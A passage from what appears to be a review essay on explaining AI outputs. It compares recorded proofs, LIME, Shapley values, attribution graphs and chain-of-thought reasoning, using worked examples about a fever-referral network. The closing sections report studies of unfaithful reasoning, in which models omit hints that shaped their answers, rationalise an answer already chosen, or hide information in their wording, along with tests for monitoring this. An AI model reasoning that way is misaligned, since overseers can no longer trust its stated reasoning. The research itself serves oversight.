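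The third study used made-up words so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. A typical line was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". The average score was 2.36 out of 12. With scores this low, a difference between displays is hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence that the display doesn't matter. Alrabbaa and colleagues also suspect that some people rushed, since several finished in under 15 minutes. The preference for short proofs comes from the first study, which had no objective test of understanding, so people may like reading short proofs without understanding them any better.

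Frequent users of description logic don't agree on the question either. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten of them and asked them to compare pairs of proofs for ease of understanding. Both proofs in one pair showed that nothing could be a spicy ice cream in a deliberately altered pizza ontology. Seven users found the individual steps easier in the proof by ELK, a standard reasoner, and two preferred the steps in the other proof, which eliminated terms. The interviewers also asked whether a large proof with simple steps is easier than a small one with intricate steps. Some agreed, some agreed only up to a certain length, and others disagreed because a short proof gives a better overview. The group was unanimous only when one proof was both shorter and simpler.

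A study with more participants seems at first to contradict the preference for short proofs. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, used a logic-based system that draws conclusions such as "the Sea Witch was illegally fishing". They wrote three rules for shortening its proofs:

- merge purely logical steps and drop restatements of known facts;
- remove the inference rules that connect the facts to a conclusion;
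- remove background knowledge.

They recruited 123 people online and kept the answers of 111. Each participant saw six conclusions about weather or crime at sea, with a simpler and a more detailed explanation side by side. They rated both on a seven-point scale for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, they rated the more detailed explanation significantly higher on all five questions. (The threshold for significance was 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05.)

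Merging the logical steps made no significant difference to the ratings, and many participants described the full version as repetitive. They didn't miss being told that 35 degrees is more than 25, but they often wanted the connecting rules. Five people with a defence background did the same task for the cases at sea, and one said they needed the legal definition of illegal fishing to make sense of the conclusion, since the offence doesn't have to involve any fish. Participants disagreed about the value of background knowledge. One valued learning that the air was humid in a prediction of thunderstorm asthma, while others found such details obvious.

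This fits the students' preference for short proofs, because the short versions omitted or merged only easy steps. The two studies suggest that readers want to skip steps they would have filled in themselves and keep whatever connects the facts to the conclusion. Inference Web's abstractor can do this if the merged step keeps a rule that readers recognise. However, Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction and acknowledge that they didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

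The best evidence that a formal proof can improve understanding comes from Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*. They used language models to translate written proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and linked the two versions. The reader sees the written proof but can choose a number and see each step worked out for it. For the theorem that *x*² − 1 is not prime when *x* is a whole number above 2, setting *x* to 2 gives 3, which is prime, and the display marks the step that fails. A reader can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

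Sixteen computer science students used this tool for one pair of theorems and a written proof with a chatbot for another, in one-hour sessions over Zoom. They had 15 minutes with each pair and then answered questions from memory. An instructor who didn't know which tool they had used compared their descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written after using the linked proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other. On the remaining questions, the students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the linked proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. Their ability to put scrambled steps back in order did not differ significantly between the two.

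These differences are large for such a small study, and they appear in what students understood as well as in what they preferred. But the theorems were simple and algebraic, and Kambhamettu and colleagues had to revise their prompts several times to prepare some of the proofs. The study also compared two complete systems, so its results don't separate the effect of the Lean proof from the effect of the slider. The students asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions each on average, and a chatbot that gave worked examples without being asked might have done better.

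### Which findings could apply to learned models

None of these studies gave readers a proof of a learned model's output. CALO came closest, since some of its procedures were learned, but the interviews were about trust in the whole assistant. Applying these findings to learned models is therefore an extrapolation.

Readers of a neural network's trace would probably also dislike trivial steps, since the trace contains little else, and be interested in provenance. A clinic can easily give a doctor the name of whoever recorded the patient's symptoms and the version of the network it ran. The wish for connecting rules is harder to satisfy. A definition of illegal fishing helps because the reader learns something about the law, but a note that *h*₁ is twice the fever value plus the cough value minus 1 would not explain why the fever value is doubled.

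The most promising finding is that students understood a proof better when they could try their own examples. This fits Buijsman's emphasis on what would have happened with a different input. Running a model again is easy, so a doctor could switch the vaccination input on and off and see which steps of the fever network's calculation change. If the input were 784 pixels, however, she wouldn't know which ones to change. She also couldn't interpret the intermediate values, whereas a student could read the intermediate statements in the Lean proofs.

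The low scores in description logic are also a warning, because those proofs were short and every line was an English sentence, whereas interpolants for the heart-attack network averaged 51 conditions before simplification.

Researchers could test this directly by showing some nurses the fever network's full trace, others the shorter proof, and a third group only the two facts that the shorter proof starts from, then asking them all to predict the network's output for other patients. The third group matters because Alrabbaa and colleagues still regard it as an open question, even for description logic, whether seeing a proof helps people more than seeing only its premises.

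## What recorded proofs gain and lose against explanations made afterwards

A nurse might be able to predict the fever network's output without a proof, by running the network on different patients and seeing how its output changes. LIME and Shapley values, the two best-known post hoc methods, automate this using only a model's inputs and outputs.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a single prediction in four steps:

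1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many copies of the case with some parts removed at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a sum with one number for each of a few parts. It should agree best with the copies that have the most weight.

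The numbers in the simple model are the explanation. If *f* is the original model and *x* is the case, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*).

Here *π* is the weighting by closeness to *x*, *L* is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of words.

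The fever network has only eight possible inputs, so nothing has to be random. Take the patient with a fever, a cough and no recent vaccination, and count "refer" as 1 and "don't refer" as 0. The fitted numbers depend on how quickly the weight falls as patients differ more from this one:

| Weighting | Fever | Cough | No vaccination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count only patients with at most one change | 1 | 0 | 0 |
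| Halve the weight for each change | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Count all eight patients equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A nurse who saw the top row would conclude that vaccination is irrelevant, and one who saw the bottom row would conclude that it matters a third as much as fever. Each row is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, so the nurse's conclusion depends on which neighbourhood someone chose.

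Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of patches can't explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

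Even so, LIME can expose serious faults. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it hadn't trained on. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it elsewhere. A full arithmetic trace would also have included these words, but a reader would have had to find them among all the other terms.

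### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) explains a model's output using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The method gives each input a share of the difference between that output and the model's average output.

The calculation starts with the average output over all patients, called the base value. It then reveals the patient's facts one at a time and credits each fact with the change in the average. A fact's credit can depend on which others are already known, so the method averages over every possible order. For *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

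*φ*ᵢ = sum, over the sets *S* without *i*, of |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v*(*S*) is the average output for patients who share this patient's values on *S*.

If all eight inputs are equally likely, the base value is 3/8 = 0.375, because the network refers three of the eight kinds of patient. Among patients with a fever, the average is 0.75. It is 0.5 among those with a cough, among those without a recent vaccination, and among those with both of these features. A fever together with either of them guarantees a referral. This gives the following credits for each order:

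| Order of revealing the facts | Fever | Cough | No vaccination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fever, cough, vaccination | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fever, vaccination, cough | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cough, fever, vaccination | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Cough, vaccination, fever | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Vaccination, fever, cough | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Vaccination, cough, fever | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Average** | **0.458** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

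The three scores add up to 0.625, which is 1 − 0.375. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing input gets no credit, and that an input's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every situation. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. LIME's usual settings don't give Shapley values, so the resulting scores violate local accuracy or the last condition. In the table of LIME weightings, for example, the sum in the middle row gives 1.04 for this patient, but the network's output is 1.

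The uniqueness theorem offers limited reassurance because the scores also depend on the other patients. If nine in ten patients had been vaccinated recently, and fever and cough were as common as before, the scores for the cough and the missing vaccination would each rise from 0.083 to 0.15 for the same network and patient.

Exact calculation is also slow, since the number of sets *S* doubles with each added input. Programs therefore estimate the scores from samples, often treating the inputs as independent. They may then run the model on patients who couldn't exist, such as someone with a temperature of 40 °C and no fever. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful scores. The scores should depend only on the model's behaviour for inputs that can occur, and an input should get zero if it adds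 no information about the output once the others are known. The paper argues that methods which give each input and time a single overall score can't satisfy both conditions. Its subject is forecasting, so the result doesn't automatically apply to a clinic's yes-or-no inputs.

### Four explanations of one referral

| Method | Result for this patient | What the method needs | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
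| LIME | 0.89, 0.22, 0.22 | The ability to run the model | Nothing, but one can measure the fit |
| Shapley values | 0.458, 0.083, 0.083 | The ability to run the model, and a population of patients | The exact scores add up to the output minus the average |
| Sufficient reason | Fever and cough | A description of the model that a solver can use | No change in the other input can alter the output |
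| Recorded trace | Six steps ending in a score of 3 | The model's weights | These steps produce the output |

The two scores of 0.083 correctly indicate that fever matters most, but they don't show that a cough and a missing vaccination can substitute for each other. Losing the cough would change the referral only if the patient had also been vaccinated, though someone reading the scores might assume it would always make a referral slightly less likely. The sufficient reasons make the substitution clear, because both include fever and each includes one of the other two facts.

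The scores contain some information that is hard to get from the trace. If this patient had been vaccinated, the network would still compute a score of 3, and only one intermediate sum would change. But the Shapley value of the cough would rise from 0.083 to 0.292, because the referral would then depend on the cough.

### The argument for a recorded proof

The case for recording a proof and then shortening it seems to need three premises:

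- The record matches what the system computed.
- An explanation that matches the computation is better than one that doesn't.
- Abstraction shortens the record without losing the match.

If all three are true, the shortened proof is better than an approximation that someone fits afterwards.

A record can match the computation and still omit the reasons for a result. IBM's records correctly stated that an annotator had processed a sentence and returned "person", but they treated this as a single step and didn't show how the annotator arrived at that label. Recording one part of the computation can also mislead. According to *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), researchers found that many supposedly interpretable designs don't provide faithful explanations. Attention weights, for example, are part of the computation, but critics found that they often don't faithfully explain the model's output.

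Even a coarse record accurately shows how data moved between programs, which is enough to find the step that confused Fred Center with a convicted fraudster. Where it isn't enough, the developers can record the arithmetic too. This is a good argument for recorded proofs in systems with many components, but not in one large network, whose arithmetic is too long to read.

An explanation that matches the system's actual steps may not be better when those steps have no human meaning. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that explanations have mostly followed what AI systems could produce, not what users wanted, and that users may get little from an account of the mechanism. The developer of the newsgroup classifier learned more from a rough list of words than she would have from the classifier's exact arithmetic.

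But a rough explanation can also be worse than none. A nurse who believed the LIME result that gave vaccination a weight of zero would wrongly expect the network to refer a vaccinated patient with a fever and no cough. So if a reader understands two explanations equally well, the one that matches what the system did has the advantage. With a neural network, the reader more often has to choose between an exact explanation that nobody can read and a readable one that may be wrong.

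The premise about abstraction holds for TonysSpecialty, because class inheritance expands into exactly the steps the prover took. It fails for the fever network, where a separate search found the short proof afterwards, using only the fever and the cough. That proof is therefore a post hoc explanation, not an abstraction of the trace. Those two facts are also sufficient for the clinic's decision tree. This is probably the most damaging objection, because the argument works only if the short proof and the record are the same thing.

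A sufficient reason still gives a guarantee that LIME doesn't, and a user may care more about that guarantee than about what each neuron did. But the guarantee comes from checking every possible input, so it isn't an argument for recording the computation.

Calling any of this a proof can also mislead readers. "The patient should see a doctor" looks more certain at the bottom of twelve numbered lines than the same words on a screen, yet the lines prove only what the network's output is. Researchers who studied how people read proofs measured preferences and understanding, not whether a proof made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. A developer can reduce the risk by ending the record with "the network's output is 'refer'" and putting the network's error rate next to it. Shapley values could create a similar impression, because a score given to three decimal places looks exact even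 though it depends on an assumed population.

### Where post hoc methods do better

LIME can explain a model that its user can run but not inspect, such as a competitor's or one that a company offers only over the internet. It works on any type of model, including neural networks, collections of decision trees and types not yet invented. A recorded trace, by contrast, requires the developers' cooperation. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues for finding sufficient reasons requires someone to write the model as constraints that a solver can handle.

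Explaining a prediction afterwards often takes little computing time. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a model with 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by an image network took about ten minutes. Finding sufficient reasons for the predictions of much smaller networks that recognise traffic signs took far longer.

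Post hoc methods also suit contrastive questions. Chari and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks why she should use a new drug instead of the one she normally prescribes. A trace contains only the steps towards the system's recommendation, so it doesn't cover her usual drug. Suppose a nurse asks why the fever network didn't refer a vaccinated patient with a fever and no cough. Running the network three more times, with one fact changed each time, shows that it would have referred him if he had been coughing or unvaccinated.

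The two approaches can be used together here. A PML record of the exact model version and input lets someone who asks such a question a year later run the right network.

### A test for inherent explainability

Ribeiro and colleagues explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one, which assumes people can understand the simple one. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) point out in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that researchers usually take this for granted, especially for regressions and decision trees. They propose a test that a developer could apply and a regulator could check.

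The developer draws the model as a graph of operations, divides it into parts, and writes an annotation for each. An annotation consists of a hypothesis about what the part does, in words the audience understands, and evidence that the hypothesis is true. More annotations explain how the parts combine. The model passes if:

- every annotation for a part is valid;
- the parts cover every node of the graph;
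- a valid annotation explains every combination of parts; and
- the annotation at the top covers the whole model, from inputs to outputs.

The fever network passes with three annotations. The neuron *h*₁ is active when the patient has a fever, *h*₂ is active when the patient has had a recent vaccination and has no cough, and the network refers the patient when *h*₁ is active and *h*₂ isn't. The table of all eight inputs is the evidence for these annotations. The six-step trace includes every neuron but none of these descriptions, so it is much less informative.

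A regression with five inputs also passes, because "these five contributions add up" is easy to understand. With 10,000 inputs, a developer can still explain each one, but telling people that 10,000 contributions add up helps almost nobody. Merry and colleagues suggest that grouping the inputs under headings such as "demographics" would help if natural groups exist.

The main example used by Merry and colleagues is PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. It has 12 predictors and three interactions between them. They wrote 12 annotations for the predictors, four for clinical groups and one for the whole model. The annotation for age states that each extra year raises the risk by about 7–8%, and gives the coefficient as evidence. They drafted the annotations with generative AI and then checked them against the original publications.

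The test separates understanding a model from agreeing with it, since Merry and colleagues accept that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". But it relies on judgement where the decision is hardest. They acknowledge that the single annotation for 10,000 inputs meets the formal conditions, and reject it because an audience wouldn't find it useful. They also report no study of whether clinicians understood the PREDICT annotations.

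Their argument about dense neural networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, is weaker. A small network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections, so they conclude that searching for meaningful parts is intractable. It would be if researchers had to try every set, but those who wrote compact proofs for small transformers found useful structure by experimenting with the models. The test is also only a sufficient condition, so a network that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

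### Attribution graphs

Some researchers now look for steps inside large language models that people can name. Neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore train a replacement for part of the model. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given text, and many respond to something that people can describe. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs, and its links show how much each node adds to the next.

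When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one path through the graph estimates the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. This looks a lot like a derivation. Each feature's value comes from a sum of the contributions to it, as in the fever network, but the features have labels such as "sum ends in 5".

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features in the real model. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

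Unlike a recorded proof, the graph describes the replacement model. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original for only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. The researchers therefore add error nodes to each graph to make up the difference, so that the outputs match exactly. An error node contributes to later steps, but nothing leads to it. PML would at least require a source for such a leaf. In one prompt, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

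*What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that better features have not helped us understand this error term, and that it might be irreducible.

The graphs also take the model's attention as given. The model answered "B" (1945) to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

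Even so, an unedited graph can have millions of links, so researchers have to shorten it. A program removes the least influential nodes, which typically cuts their number tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, because no automatic method could produce all the groups that Ameisen and colleagues needed. Labelling is also laborious. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a first experiment in which annotating printed activations took several days, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the work. Labels can be wrong even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9".

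Unlike a derived rule in Inference Web, a supernode expands into features of the replacement model, so whether the original model works the same way still has to be tested. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching off the first in the original model. Predictions were reasonably good for the next layer but much worse over many layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 for similar graphs of three image generators. Computing one graph took between 17 and 65 minutes for the two models timed. Anthropic's description of the graphs in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that they "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output, seems fair.

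Partial traces can still be useful for finding errors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* treats attribution graphs as execution traces and trains a classifier to recognise the graphs of incorrect reasoning steps. The structure of the graphs predicted errors well, but the patterns that indicated errors differed between kinds of task. A reader using this method would rely on a second learned model to judge the trace of the first.

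### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is much easier to read than an attribution graph, and it often has the form of a justification, with premises, intermediate conclusions and an answer. But the model generates this text the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that a sentence such as "Therefore the answer is B" describes the step that led to B.

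Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a chain can be unfaithful, with a test for each:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
| --- | --- |
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible argument for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the chain mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't reflect that computation | Alter or remove parts of the chain, and check whether the answer changes as expected |
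| The model hides information in its choice of words | Paraphrase the chain, and check whether performance drops |

Most of the available figures come from tests in which a researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

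The models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. On average, they acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to a user's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. A keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Three classifiers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases, and two of them agreed little more often than chance on hints about a user's opinion. This makes it hard to compare rates across studies, though the finding that models often omit an influence doesn't depend on the exact figure. The tests are also easy to pass, since a chain can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

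Training a model to reason at length seems to make its stated reasoning more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mentioned influential cues significantly more often than other models. But newer models aren't consistently better. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. OpenAI also found that Astra was substantially better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when instructed to. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman conclude that no leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of failure.

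Researchers have begun to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds small attribution graphs for individual sentences in a chain of thought. A mismatch between a sentence and its graph can reveal that the sentence is unfaithful, but the graphs are approximations, so it could also mean that the graph is wrong.

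In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young describes, a language model translates a question into a program, in Python or the logic language Datalog, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The written steps are the calculation itself, so nobody has to check whether they match it, and a system could record them in PML as it would a theorem prover's. The method works only for questions that can be expressed as programs. A learned model still does the translation, and if it mistranslates the question, the answer can be wrong even when every recorded step is correct.
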